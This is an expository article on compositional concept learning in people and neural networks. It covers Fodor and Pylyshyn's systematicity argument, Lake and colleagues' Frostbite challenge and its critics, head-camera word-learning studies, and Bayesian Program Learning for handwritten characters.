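# Compositional Concept Learning in People and Machines

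## What does it mean to learn a concept from parts?

Compositional concept learning is the ability to learn a new concept from one or a few examples and immediately combine it with concepts one already has. A child who has just learned what "skip" means can also follow "skip backwards" and "skip around a cone twice" without being taught either phrase. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what sort of mind or machine can do this, and Lake and Baroni (2023) use the "skip" example to introduce the question in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*.

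A concept here is whatever a person knows about a kind of thing, action or relation that lets them deal with new cases of it. People use this knowledge for more than sorting. In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, described what people can do after seeing a single picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle. They can pick out other vehicles of the same kind, draw a new one, divide it into parts, and invent a different vehicle along similar lines. Learning a new concept or task from one or a handful of examples is called few-shot learning, or one-shot learning if there is only one. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, cites experiments in which three-year-olds learned the meaning of a new word from one example.

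Parab also asks the reader to imagine a cow with pink zebra stripes. Presumably nobody has a picture of this animal in memory, so the reader combines the concepts of a cow, pink and a zebra. This is compositionality, which means building the meaning or structure of a whole from its parts and the way they combine. The way they combine matters as much as the parts do, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" use the same words but mean different things. A simple example of compositionality is "brown cow", which is true of a thing exactly when the thing is brown and is a cow. The idiom "kick the bucket" is a counterexample, because knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean does not help someone work out that the phrase means to die.

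Both phrases come from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose 1988 article *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* started much of the argument. They were mostly interested in a related property, systematicity, which means that a mind able to handle one combination of parts can also handle related combinations of the same parts. They imagine someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since someone can know "cat" without ever having come across "deciduous conifer". So the child has to learn "skip" separately from every other verb, but once she knows it, she can use it in combinations without learning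 each one.

Productivity is the ability to produce or understand structures never met before, including longer and more deeply nested ones. "It's raining" can be extended to "She knows that it's raining", and then to "He believes that she knows that it's raining", with no obvious limit. In practice people do stop, and some sentences become hard to understand after only a little nesting. For example, "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is grammatical but nearly unreadable. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limits of memory and attention rather than of knowledge. They point out that nesting alone can't be the cause, because people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which a dog chases a cat that has eaten a rat, and each animal adds another clause.

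### Why one example can be enough

A few examples are never enough to determine a concept. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess which other strings are. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5" because she is thinking about the number line. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because he expects valid strings to share characters with the one he has seen. Both guesses fit the evidence equally well. The learners differ in their inductive biases, meaning whatever leads a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. People bring many such biases to language. Lake and Baroni discuss one called mutual exclusivity, the tendency to assume that a different word must have a different meaning.

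Statisticians have a way of putting numbers on this. The prior is the probability a learner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, P(h | d) is its posterior probability given data d, and P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true. The denominator, P(d), is the average probability of the data across all hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

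Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses about the strings. Either the last number always continues the count, or it is a random digit from 0 to 9. After "1,2", a final 3 has probability 1 under the counting hypothesis and 1/10 under the random one. If the learner starts with a prior of 0.5 for each, this one example raises the posterior for counting to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

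If a learner instead starts with a prior of one in a thousand for counting, her posterior after the same string is about 0.01. Each further string that fits multiplies the odds by ten, so her posterior rises to about 0.09 after two strings, 0.5 after three and 0.91 after four, which is the confidence the other learner reached after one. A learner whose prior for counting was zero would stay at zero however many strings he saw.

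The prior has to suit the world. If the strings really were random, the first learner would have mistaken a coincidence for a pattern and would need another string to correct the mistake. An example also can't help a learner choose between hypotheses that fit it equally well. "1,2 -> 3" fits counting exactly as well as it fits the hypothesis that the last number is the sum of the other two, so seeing it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and the learner's preference between them comes entirely from her prior.

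### Schemas

People might get a good prior by keeping the general shape of the cases they have met and reusing it, which is an old idea in psychology. Frederic Bartlett called this a schema in his 1932 book *Remembering*, and defined it as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, read him as meaning an unconscious, generic structure that the mind abstracts from many particular instances. Bartlett gave the example of a skilled tennis player, who can return a ball from a spot where no ball has ever come to her before, so her skill can't consist of a stock of fixed movements. Brewer and Nakamura add the example of someone who walks into an unfamiliar office. The office schema he already has helps him, but it is also why he may later remember filing cabinets that weren't there.

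Bartlett was vague about what a schema contains, but later theorists, including David Rumelhart, were more specific. Simply Psychology's *Schema Theory In Psychology* summarises Rumelhart's view that schemas have variables, can contain other schemas, and represent knowledge at every level of abstraction. The variables are the important addition. In the restaurant script that Bower and colleagues (1979) set out, a customer enters, orders, eats and leaves, and each stage has its own smaller steps. A reader who learns that John had the lasagna fills the customer variable with John and the food variable with lasagna, and can then infer an unmentioned menu and bill. A schema is therefore an abstract, reusable structure with open slots (parts, relations or steps) that many particular cases can fill.

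The best-known experiments on analogical problem solving use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to send in several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave people a story about a general who takes a fortress by sending small units down many roads at once. According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle unaided and about 30 per cent after reading the story. When the experimenters hinted that the story might be useful, the figure rose to between 75 and 92 per cent, so most people remembered what they needed but hadn't noticed that it applied.

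Three years later Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried to get people to notice. Asking them to summarise the one story did little, as did giving them the underlying principle in words or as a diagram. Adding a second story with the same structure worked. People who had to describe how two stories were alike often arrived at the general pattern in the process, and the principle and the diagram became very helpful. People who wrote better descriptions, meaning ones that included more of the key features of the converging-forces solution (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989), were more likely to solve the doctor's problem. This is a correlation, and more able people may have both written better descriptions and solved more puzzles. Ability is a less likely explanation for the advantage of two stories over one. Catrambone and Holyoak also point out that the puzzle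 came immediately after the stories, which is unusual in everyday life.

Lake and colleagues' 2015 paper, which is mainly about handwriting, borrows the psychologists' word "schema." Their model represents a type of character as "an abstract schema of parts, subparts, and relations." The parts are pen strokes, the subparts are the smaller movements that make up a stroke, and the relations are the places where one stroke begins on another. The letter A is a schema, and each handwritten A fills it in slightly differently. The model also learns its priors from practice on other alphabets, so here the schema and the prior are nearly the same idea.

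### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network consists of simple linked units, and on the surface nothing in it looks like a schema. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. During training, the network produces an output for some input. An algorithm, usually backpropagation, then works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights so that the output would have been slightly closer to the right one. This process repeats over many examples, and whatever the network learns is stored in the weights.

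A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) in a text. Griffiths and colleagues note that these models routinely train on trillions of tokens, whereas a human learner needs only an estimated 10 million to 100 million words. They attribute the difference to inductive bias. By the arithmetic above, a learner that needs so many more examples started with a less helpful prior.

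Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of network that did not exist in 1988. Through a mechanism called attention, a transformer can draw on information from other positions in a sequence at each position, and it works out for each input which of them matter. Given "skip backwards", it can combine its information on "skip" with its information on "backwards", and if an example of skipping appeared earlier in the input, it can use that too. Griffiths and colleagues liken this to a computer looking something up at an address in its memory, which is a rather symbolic operation for a network.

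### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

What people did have in 1988 was connectionism, a movement that proposed neural networks as a theory of the mind. (Rumelhart, who gave schemas their variables, was one of its leaders.) It was meant to replace the older picture, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call Classical, of the mind as something that stores and manipulates structured symbols. Their case against it runs as follows:

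1. Thought is systematic.
2. If minds are symbol systems, systematicity is just what one would expect.
3. If minds are networks that learn associations, it isn't.
4. So networks of that kind are poor models of the mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that thought is systematic from the fact that language is. English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, anyone who can think one of these thoughts must be able to think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that the same is true of animals, since it would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They think the argument from productivity is also sound, but it assumes that people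 could in principle understand indefinitely many sentences, which a connectionist might not accept. The argument from systematicity needs only everyday facts about what speakers can say.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the claim about symbols with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire." A symbol system represents this as a three-place relation, I(a, b, c), using the relation, the three names and a rule for putting names in places. The same parts are enough to represent I(b, c, a), which is Bill introducing Claire to Ann. Inference works the same way. The step from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" to "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" depends only on the form, so it is available whoever did the introducing. One could design a symbol system in which only Ann ever introduces anybody, but that would take an extra rule,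 and the rule would need explaining.

Networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood them, differ in that their representations have no parts. One node stands for the thought that John loves the girl and another for the thought that the girl loves John. The labels a researcher gives the nodes look alike but don't affect how the network runs, and a network could have one node without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn think spreading each thought across many units makes little difference. A network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". They suggest it could draw such conclusions only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday.

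A connectionist may reply that a network can be built with both nodes, one for aRb and one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree, but say that what needs explaining is why nature only ever produces minds that have both. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list, which is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, and none has only three, an analysis into a, b and R helps explain why, while a list does not.

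Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might be a network that implements a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Connectionism would then be a theory of the implementation. Their view therefore allowed for a network that behaved systematically, but they wanted connectionists to explain why it had to. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone has explained this.

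## What did Lake and colleagues say deep learning was missing?

By 2016 neural networks were popular again. Deep learning, which means training networks with many layers, had taken over speech recognition and nearly halved the error rate on the hardest test of object recognition, and a program called AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked whether a network was the right kind of thing to explain a mind. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) asked the more practical question of what a network would still need in order to learn as a person does. They thought future networks might well have the abilities they found missing, and they did not object to engineers who don't care whether their systems resemble people.

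Lake and Tenenbaum had written about handwriting together the year before. Their new co-authors were Tomer Ullman, who studies intuitive physics and psychology, and Samuel Gershman, who studies reinforcement learning and memory. The published version came out in 2017 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long article with short responses to it (27 in this case) and the authors' reply.

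Lake and colleagues start by contrasting two views of learning. On the pattern-recognition view, a learner searches many examples for features that go with a label or a reward, so that she can predict it next time. On the model-building view, a learner works out how a situation operates and keeps the result as an internal model, now usually called a world model. She can use it to explain what she sees, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. Lake and colleagues compare this learner to a scientist, who wants to predict nature but also to know why it behaves as it does. They grant that some connectionist work of the 1980s was closer to model building. They mostly criticise the large networks of their own day, which researchers had trained to classify pictures or maximise a score.

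### The Frostbite challenge

Their main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player controls a figure who has to build an igloo before a timer runs out by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. When he lands on a white floe, it adds a piece to the igloo, then turns blue and adds no more pieces. Once the igloo is complete, he has to get inside. He can collect fish for extra points and has to avoid birds and polar bears.

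In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a network called the DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 Atari games, starting from scratch on each one. The network received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it reached human level or better on 29 games. It did badly on Frostbite. The professional gamer they compared it with had about two hours of practice and averaged 4,335 points over 30 sessions of up to five minutes. The DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times as much as the professional had. It also went back over each stored frame about eight more times on average during training.

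Ullman and Tenenbaum then each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and tried the game themselves. The table compares their scores with those of the professional, the DQN and a later, improved DQN at several points in its training.

| Player | Play so far | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | about 1.5% |
| DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 5 hours | under 2% |
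| Improved DQN | 100 hours | about 8% |
| Improved DQN | 200 hours | about 44% |
| Professional gamer | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Ullman | about 5 minutes | 81% |
| Ullman | 15 minutes | 180% |
| Tenenbaum | about 5 minutes | 94% |
| Tenenbaum | 20 minutes at most | 155% |

The improved network eventually reached 172 per cent of the professional's score, or 96 per cent by the stricter test that Lake and colleagues used in their preprint. So networks could learn the game, and the argument is about how long they took. The human side of the comparison is loose, because Ullman and Tenenbaum report single sessions, whereas the professional's figure is an average of thirty, and two researchers writing a paper about Frostbite are not typical beginners. But correcting for these differences would still leave a large gap. Ullman needed about five minutes to reach a level that the improved network had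 not reached after 200 hours, which is 2,400 times as long.

As part of the challenge, Lake and colleagues also list eleven new goals that they think a person who knows Frostbite could take up immediately. A player could try to score as little as possible, finish just under 300 points, or beat the friend beside her by a margin too small to embarrass him. She could stay alive as long as possible, die as fast as possible, or finish every level just before time runs out. She could head for levels she has never seen without caring about points, hunt for hidden secrets, catch as many fish as possible, step on every floe exactly once, or teach someone else to play. They call this a conjecture, and nobody tested it, but it is hard to doubt.

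The DQN could do none of this without more training, and the reason lies in what it learns. For every state of the game s and every action a, it estimates a number Q(s, a), the total future reward a player can expect after taking that action and then playing as well as possible. This number obeys the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for a little less. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A player with a model of the game knows R and P separately. When her goal changes, R changes, but the floes drift as before, so she can keep P and work out new values. The DQN is model-free, so it learns Q directly from experience without learning R and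 P separately.

Suppose one jump will earn 10 points for a floe and 20 for a fish, and another will earn 30 points for three floes. Ignoring discounting, the network assigns both jumps a value of 30. If the goal changes to catching fish, these values give no reason to prefer the first jump, because they don't show which points came from fish.

Lake and colleagues speculate that a newcomer to Frostbite quickly infers a general schema of the game, covering its goals, the types of object in it and how they interact. A reviewer of an early draft objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while the DQN has no prior experience, so the two are solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. People never start from scratch, and they wrote that this "is the secret to their success." In terms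 of Bayes' rule, the person has a far better prior than the network, which leaves the questions of what that prior contains and how the person acquired it.

### What infants start with

Lake and colleagues say deep learning is missing, among other things, "start-up software," abilities that appear so early in childhood that all later learning can draw on them. They stay neutral on whether these abilities are innate, since even abilities learned in the first two months of life would be in place before anyone tries the video game Frostbite.

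One such ability is intuitive physics. Two-month-old infants expect objects to keep existing, hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. A few months later, they expect liquids to behave differently. One explanation is that the mind contains something like a physics engine, the software that simulates how objects move in a video game. A person would build a rough mental copy of a scene, with approximate weights and friction, and run it forward to predict what happens. In 2013 Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum found that a model of this kind closely fitted adults' judgements about whether towers of wooden blocks would fall. The same simulation can also predict what would happen if the blocks were glued together or made of ice.

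Researchers at Facebook instead trained a network called PhysNet to judge the stability of towers directly from pictures. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better than people on synthetic images. However, it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes, and it could judge only the stability of towers of two to four blocks. Each change to the question might require new training. Lake and colleagues concede that people have also had an enormous amount of experience with falling objects, but they argue that people can use this experience to answer nearly any question about objects, including what to do about the polar bear in the later levels of Frostbite.

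The other early ability is intuitive psychology. Infants expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. Simple cues don't explain this well, because the list of cues needed soon becomes absurd. For example, a cue might mark B as bad for getting in the way when A is heading for a box. But the box may hold something harmful that A doesn't know about, in which case B is protecting A. Or A may know about it and want it anyway, in which case B is being paternalistic.

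Lake and colleagues prefer a model in which people assume that an agent has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly to get what it wants, and then reason backwards from the action to the goal. This is Bayes' rule again, with goals as the hypotheses and actions as the data. It would explain why watching an expert play for two minutes on YouTube helps so much. Someone who sees the expert steer around the birds can conclude that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one.

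### Three ingredients for learning

The remaining ingredients concern how people build new models from little data. The first is compositionality. Lake and colleagues return to the two-wheeled vehicle of the 2015 paper and describe it as wheels joined by a platform that supports a post with handlebars, parts that people know from cars, scooters and unicycles. A Frostbite screen likewise contains many copies of a few things. A player who represents "floe" once, and each floe as an instance of it, learns about all of them whenever she lands on one. She can also easily handle a new level with more floes in new places.

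Lake and colleagues accept that deep networks have some compositionality, since their deeper layers respond to parts of objects and a new object can activate a new combination of parts. But they say a model must have "explicit representations of objects, identity, and relations" to capture all of the mind's compositionality. This is about as close as they come to Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, and it is a much stronger claim than that networks need more experience.

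Causality connects the parts of a concept. Wood and banknotes are both flammable, but flammability is more central to our idea of wood because burning is one of wood's uses. Lake and colleagues give the example of a 2015 network that captioned photographs without this causal understanding. It often named the right objects but got wrong what was happening to them, such as which forces were acting and what the people in the picture were thinking. In Bayesian Program Learning, the 2015 model of handwriting, the causal part is a procedure for drawing each character.

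The last of the three is learning to learn, a phrase the psychologist Harry Harlow introduced in 1949. While learning particular concepts, a person also learns what concepts of that sort are generally like. By the time the bear appears in Frostbite, several animals have already harmed the player, so she avoids the bear without first losing a life to it.

Networks could also transfer knowledge between games, but slowly. Parisotto and colleagues trained a network to imitate expert networks on 13 games, for about 18.5 hours of play on each. With one or two million frames of a new game, it could then reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. At 60 frames a second, that is five to nine hours instead of 18 to 23. Lake and colleagues observed informally that people needed a few minutes. They suspected that practice on other games helps learners much more if they have stored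 what they learned as separate objects and causes, which they can rearrange.

### Thinking fast

A rich model is slow to use. A learner can't check every one of a vast number of possible theories, yet people understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest that the kind of neural network they have been criticising can help here. Training a network on the results of slow inference can teach it to guess the result directly from the data. This is called amortised inference, because the early computation is spread across many later inferences. Even a crude guess is useful if it rules things out. For example, someone who has no idea where the deepest point of the Pacific is still knows that the answer is a place on a map.

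Planning involves the same trade-off between speed and flexibility. A person who plans with a model of the environment can adapt to a new goal, but planning is slow. Model-free learning, which the DQN uses, allows quick action but is hard to redirect. There is good evidence that the brain uses both, and that practised skills shift from planning to habit. The model can also train the habits by generating imaginary experience for the model-free system to learn from.

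Lake and colleagues were impressed that AlphaGo already combined pattern recognition with search through possible moves. They also noted that it had learned from about 100 million games, whereas Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, had probably played about 50,000. A strong human player can cope with a hexagonal board, or one that wraps round at the edges, while people would have had to reprogram and retrain AlphaGo.

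Lake and colleagues left language off this list because, they reasoned, infants have the other ingredients before they speak. They considered it a necessary later stage of the project. They sympathised with the hope that bigger networks and much more data might be enough, but weren't sure it was realistic. They argued that evolution could select among different brain structures over millions of years, while training only adjusts the weights within a structure that researchers have fixed beforehand.

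Later events have tested this part of the article most severely, and networks have since advanced furthest in language. Still, companies enlarged the transformer, a new structure that researchers had designed by hand, rather than simply enlarging the networks of 2016. Lake and colleagues had said that the creative work was happening in roughly this kind of design.

### The critics

Much of the published discussion was about where the ingredients should come from. In their commentary, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues agreed that human-like intelligence depends at least partly on richly structured internal models, but they wanted agents to build those models themselves, without relying on detailed prior information about each domain. They also pointed out that new techniques had already reduced the data that model-free learning needed, and thought it too early to give such methods only a supporting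 role.

In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen, Suri and McClelland accepted that people use what they already know when they learn something new, but argued that a network might acquire such knowledge by learning instead of having it built in. James McClelland had led the connectionist movement with Rumelhart.

Richard Cooper argued that this would require training a network the way a child learns, with skills that build on one another and come from sight, sound and touch together, which nobody had done. He thought it unreasonable to criticize a network for needing 500 times as much practice as a person when it started with only a learning algorithm. He suggested that a network with a child's breadth of experience might acquire intuitive physics, but admitted that this was only a promise. He also noted that Fodor and Pylyshyn had ended their 1988 article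 by complaining of déjà vu.

Lake and colleagues had carefully avoided making the claim these critics disputed. They had called themselves agnostic about where the ingredients come from, and had allowed that learning might supply some of them. In practice, though, they leaned towards building ingredients in. Their own handwriting model learned part of its prior and its designers supplied the rest, which they admitted was one way it fell short of people. The two sides really disagreed about what researchers should do next.

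Other commentators doubted that these models were the right ones. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus agreed with the article's main thrust but thought its notion of a model far too narrow. Someone who knows cats can recognise a cartoon cat, a marble cat and a cloud that looks like a cat, although very different processes produced them and she may know nothing about sculpture. Children recognise letters well before they can write them properly. So people can't always be recognising things by working out how they came to be.

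Davis and Marcus's best example is of small animals carried in a closed steel box. You know that they will still be in the box when you arrive, even if you don't know what animals they are, how they move or which way you walked. A physics engine needs all of this before it can start. Simulating a few arbitrary animals and finding that none escapes would add nothing, since knowing that the box is closed already settles the matter. Davis and Marcus add that such an engine would simulate a gyroscope easily, though most people find gyroscopes baffling.

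Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford went further and doubted that people have intuitive theories at all. Most of us feel that we understand how a fridge stays cold until someone asks us to explain it, and then we can offer only a few fragments that may contradict each other. They suggested that knowledge grows like case law, by extending old cases to cover new ones. Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner also thought comparing cases was central, through analogy of the kind Gick and Holyoak studied with the tumour problem. They said people know that more heat makes water boil sooner and don't need a simulation to work it out.

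Leyla Roskan Çağlar and Stephen José Hanson objected instead to the demand for explicit representations. They argued that networks do build models, but that the models are implicit in the weights and researchers can't separate them from the learning process. If they are right, looking for symbols inside a network can't settle whether it has a model. Researchers would have to test what the network can do when the goal or the situation changes, as in the tasks on the Frostbite list.

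In their reply to commentators, *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) sorted the disagreements into nature versus nurture, coherent theories versus fragments, and symbolic versus sub-symbolic representations. They preferred to look for ways past these old debates rather than choose sides. They also agreed that many of the ingredients the commentators proposed would matter in the long run.

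### Learning from one child's head camera

How much has to be built in is partly an empirical question, and Lake later collected evidence that favours building in less. The data come from SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A network can be trained on roughly what one of these children saw and heard. If it learns the meanings of words, then learning at least that much doesn't require special built-in equipment.

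In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake used 61 hours of video from one child, known as S. They paired some 37,000 utterances with frames from the moments when someone spoke them. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, or vector, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made matching pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less so. For a frame with vector v_i, the quantity to reduce was

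−log [ exp(v_i · u_i / τ) / Σ exp(v_i · u_j / τ) ]

Here u_i is the vector of the utterance that went with the frame, the sum runs over all the utterances u_j in the batch, and τ is a small constant, set to 0.07 in the later studies. Suppose there are four utterances. If the frame is equally similar to all of them, the fraction in brackets is a quarter. If its similarity is 0.5 to the right one and 0.2 to each of the others, the fraction is about 0.96, leaving little to correct. Nobody tells the network which word in "look at the ball" goes with which thing in the picture. It has to rely on balls being in view more often when someone says "ball."

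In a test like one psychologists use with infants, the network receives a word and four frames, and has to pick the frame that shows what the word names. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time over 22 common categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. CLIP, a much more powerful general-purpose network, scored only 66.7 per cent, partly because categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in these pictures. The child's network did only modestly on 64 further categories, with pictures unlike those in the video.

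The part of the network that processed images had already been trained, without labels, on the same child's video. Orhan and Lake studied that step separately in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024). This kind of training uses the video itself as the signal, for instance by requiring similar outputs for two different crops of the same frame. Engineers still supply some structure, such as the assumption that cropping a picture doesn't change what it shows.

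The 2024 result came from one child, S, who might have been a lucky choice. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) used software to transcribe all of SAYCam, producing a dataset of 266,000 utterances and 1.77 million frames, and trained separate networks for each child. For S, the cruder automatic transcripts lowered the score from 61.6 to 56.9 per cent. Training only on videos not used in the test gave 57.1 per cent, so the network had not just memorised particular scenes. Using all of S's data, about three and a half times as much as in 2024, raised the score only to 63.2 per cent.

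On a harder test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51 per cent for S, 49 per cent for a child called Y and 43 per cent for one called A. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suggested that A's parents were often talking to each other about things the child couldn't see. Replacing the simple language network with a small transformer made no consistent difference. These results support their conclusion that many word meanings can be learned without special linguistic biases. But the network received a transcript with the words already separated, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The test also covers only common things and places that a camera can show.

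The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that we could learn nothing about children from studies like this, because the 2024 network had gone through its data up to 400 times in shuffled order, while a child lives through each day once. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lake, responded in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*. They fed their network S's video in the order S lived it. The network divided the stream into events of about three minutes and stored past material to revisit.

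On the 22-category test, the new network scored about 43 per cent. The 2024 method scored 57 per cent with shuffled data and 28 per cent, barely above guessing, with a single pass. When it could revisit its data about as often as the new network did, it scored 36 per cent. So a learner can learn something from experience in its natural order, though Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizeable gap remains.

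The new method also relies on memory stores that hold up to 60 per cent of the whole stream, and a toddler probably has nothing like this. When the researchers cut the store for video to 12 per cent, the score fell to 38.5 per cent, barely above the older method's 37.5 per cent with matched practice.

Learning single words is also very different from combining them. Jiang and colleagues represent an utterance by the average of its word vectors, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get the same representation. In one version of their network, Vong and Lake added a vector for each word's position before averaging, but the average still doesn't depend on word order. Their transformer versions could in principle use word order, but a test that presents one word at a time can't show whether they do.

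Jiang and colleagues tried two tests with short phrases. In one, the network had to choose which of two phrases, such as "wash cup" and "fill cup," matched a frame. It chose correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The other test adds an altered picture that matches the other phrase, and the network succeeds only if it gets both pictures right. The new network succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 11.5 per cent for the network with shuffled data. Guessing separately on each picture would succeed a quarter of the time. The new network was right about 59.7 per cent of the original pictures and 41.4 per cent of the altered ones. Together, these figures mean that it chose the same phrase for both pictures in about three cases out of four.

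## How can a program be learned from a single example?

The networks that learned from the head-camera videos mostly averaged the words of an utterance together, so they lost the word order. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the 2015 model of handwriting from Lake and colleagues, keeps both the parts of a concept and their arrangement. It represents a character as a probabilistic program, a procedure with random choices that generates examples of a concept when it runs. To learn a new character from one picture, BPL searches for programs that could have drawn the picture. Finding a program that explains the observed examples is called program induction.

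### Drawing a character

BPL is easier to follow from program to picture, because learning is the same process in reverse. In the supplement to the 2015 paper, Lake and colleagues give one procedure that generates a type of character and another that writes an example of it.

To generate a character, BPL first chooses the number of strokes, each of which lasts until the pen leaves the paper. Brief pauses divide a stroke into sub-strokes. The number of sub-strokes depends on the number of strokes, because characters with many strokes tend to have simple ones. BPL picks each sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 pen movements, or primitives. Each choice changes the probabilities for the next, which lets BPL reproduce right angles and movements that people often repeat. A primitive only makes some shapes more likely than others, so BPL also samples a size and five control points that determine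 the exact curve.

BPL then samples where each stroke begins. The probabilities are about 34 per cent for a position independent of the earlier strokes, 5 per cent for the start of an earlier stroke, 11 per cent for the end of one, and 50 per cent for somewhere along one. A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that begins halfway along it.

The other procedure writes the character. It varies the control points and sizes a little, as happens in handwriting, and a stroke that begins along another may begin slightly to one side. The relations between strokes stay fixed, so the upright of a T always begins on the crossbar. BPL then rescales and moves the whole character, lays ink along the pen's path, and produces a 105-by-105 grid of black or white pixels, with some blur and a few pixels flipped at random.

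Lake and colleagues write the probability of all this as one product. Call the type of character ψ, the m-th way of writing it θm, and the resulting picture Im. For M examples of the same character,

P(ψ, θ1, …, θM, I1, …, IM) = P(ψ) × ∏ P(θm | ψ) × P(Im | θm)

where the product runs from m = 1 to M. P(ψ) is the prior probability of the character, P(θm | ψ) is the probability of writing it in this particular way, and P(Im | θm) is the probability that writing it this way leaves exactly these pixels black. P(ψ) appears only once, however many examples there are, because they all come from the same program. A peculiar program has a low P(ψ), and a program that needs a lot of bending to match an example has a low P(θm | ψ).

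BPL gets nearly all of these probabilities from people's drawings of characters in 30 alphabets. Lake and colleagues cut the drawings wherever the pen had paused, which gave about 55,000 sub-strokes, and sorted them into the 1,250 primitives. They recorded how many strokes characters have and where people start them, mostly at the top left. To find out how much examples of one character vary, they fitted programs to some of the drawings, refitted the same programs to other drawings of the same characters, and measured how far the control points had moved. BPL therefore has information about what characters are usually like and how much two people's versions of one character differ before it processes a new alphabet, and these two kinds of information matter for different tasks.

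### Working back from the picture

Most people see a plus sign as two lines that cross. The same ink could also come from four short strokes that meet in the middle, or from two right angles that touch at their corners, and each way of drawing it is a different program. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each program is proportional to its prior times the probability that it would produce the image. There are far too many programs to check them all, so BPL uses quick methods to propose candidates and examines only the promising ones closely.

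It starts by thinning the ink to lines one pixel wide and marking the places where lines end or fork. A simulated pen then wanders over this skeleton until it has covered every line. At a fork it usually goes straight on, since the probability of a move falls exponentially with the angle of the turn:

P(move) ∝ exp(−λ × angle)

The constant λ sets how strongly the walk favors smaller turns. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line counts as 90. BPL repeats the walk until it has 150 candidate parses (ways of dividing the picture into strokes) or until those parses contain 100 different strokes.

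BPL next divides each stroke into sub-strokes by adding, removing and shifting pauses, and matches the pieces to its primitives. It uses the prior to choose the best few candidates and adjusts their curves and positions to fit the original pixels. It also tries different stroke orders and directions, covering every combination if the character has five strokes or fewer. For recognition, it keeps five parses and weights each in proportion to the joint probability of the program and the picture, with the weights adding up to 1. These five weighted programs approximate the full posterior.

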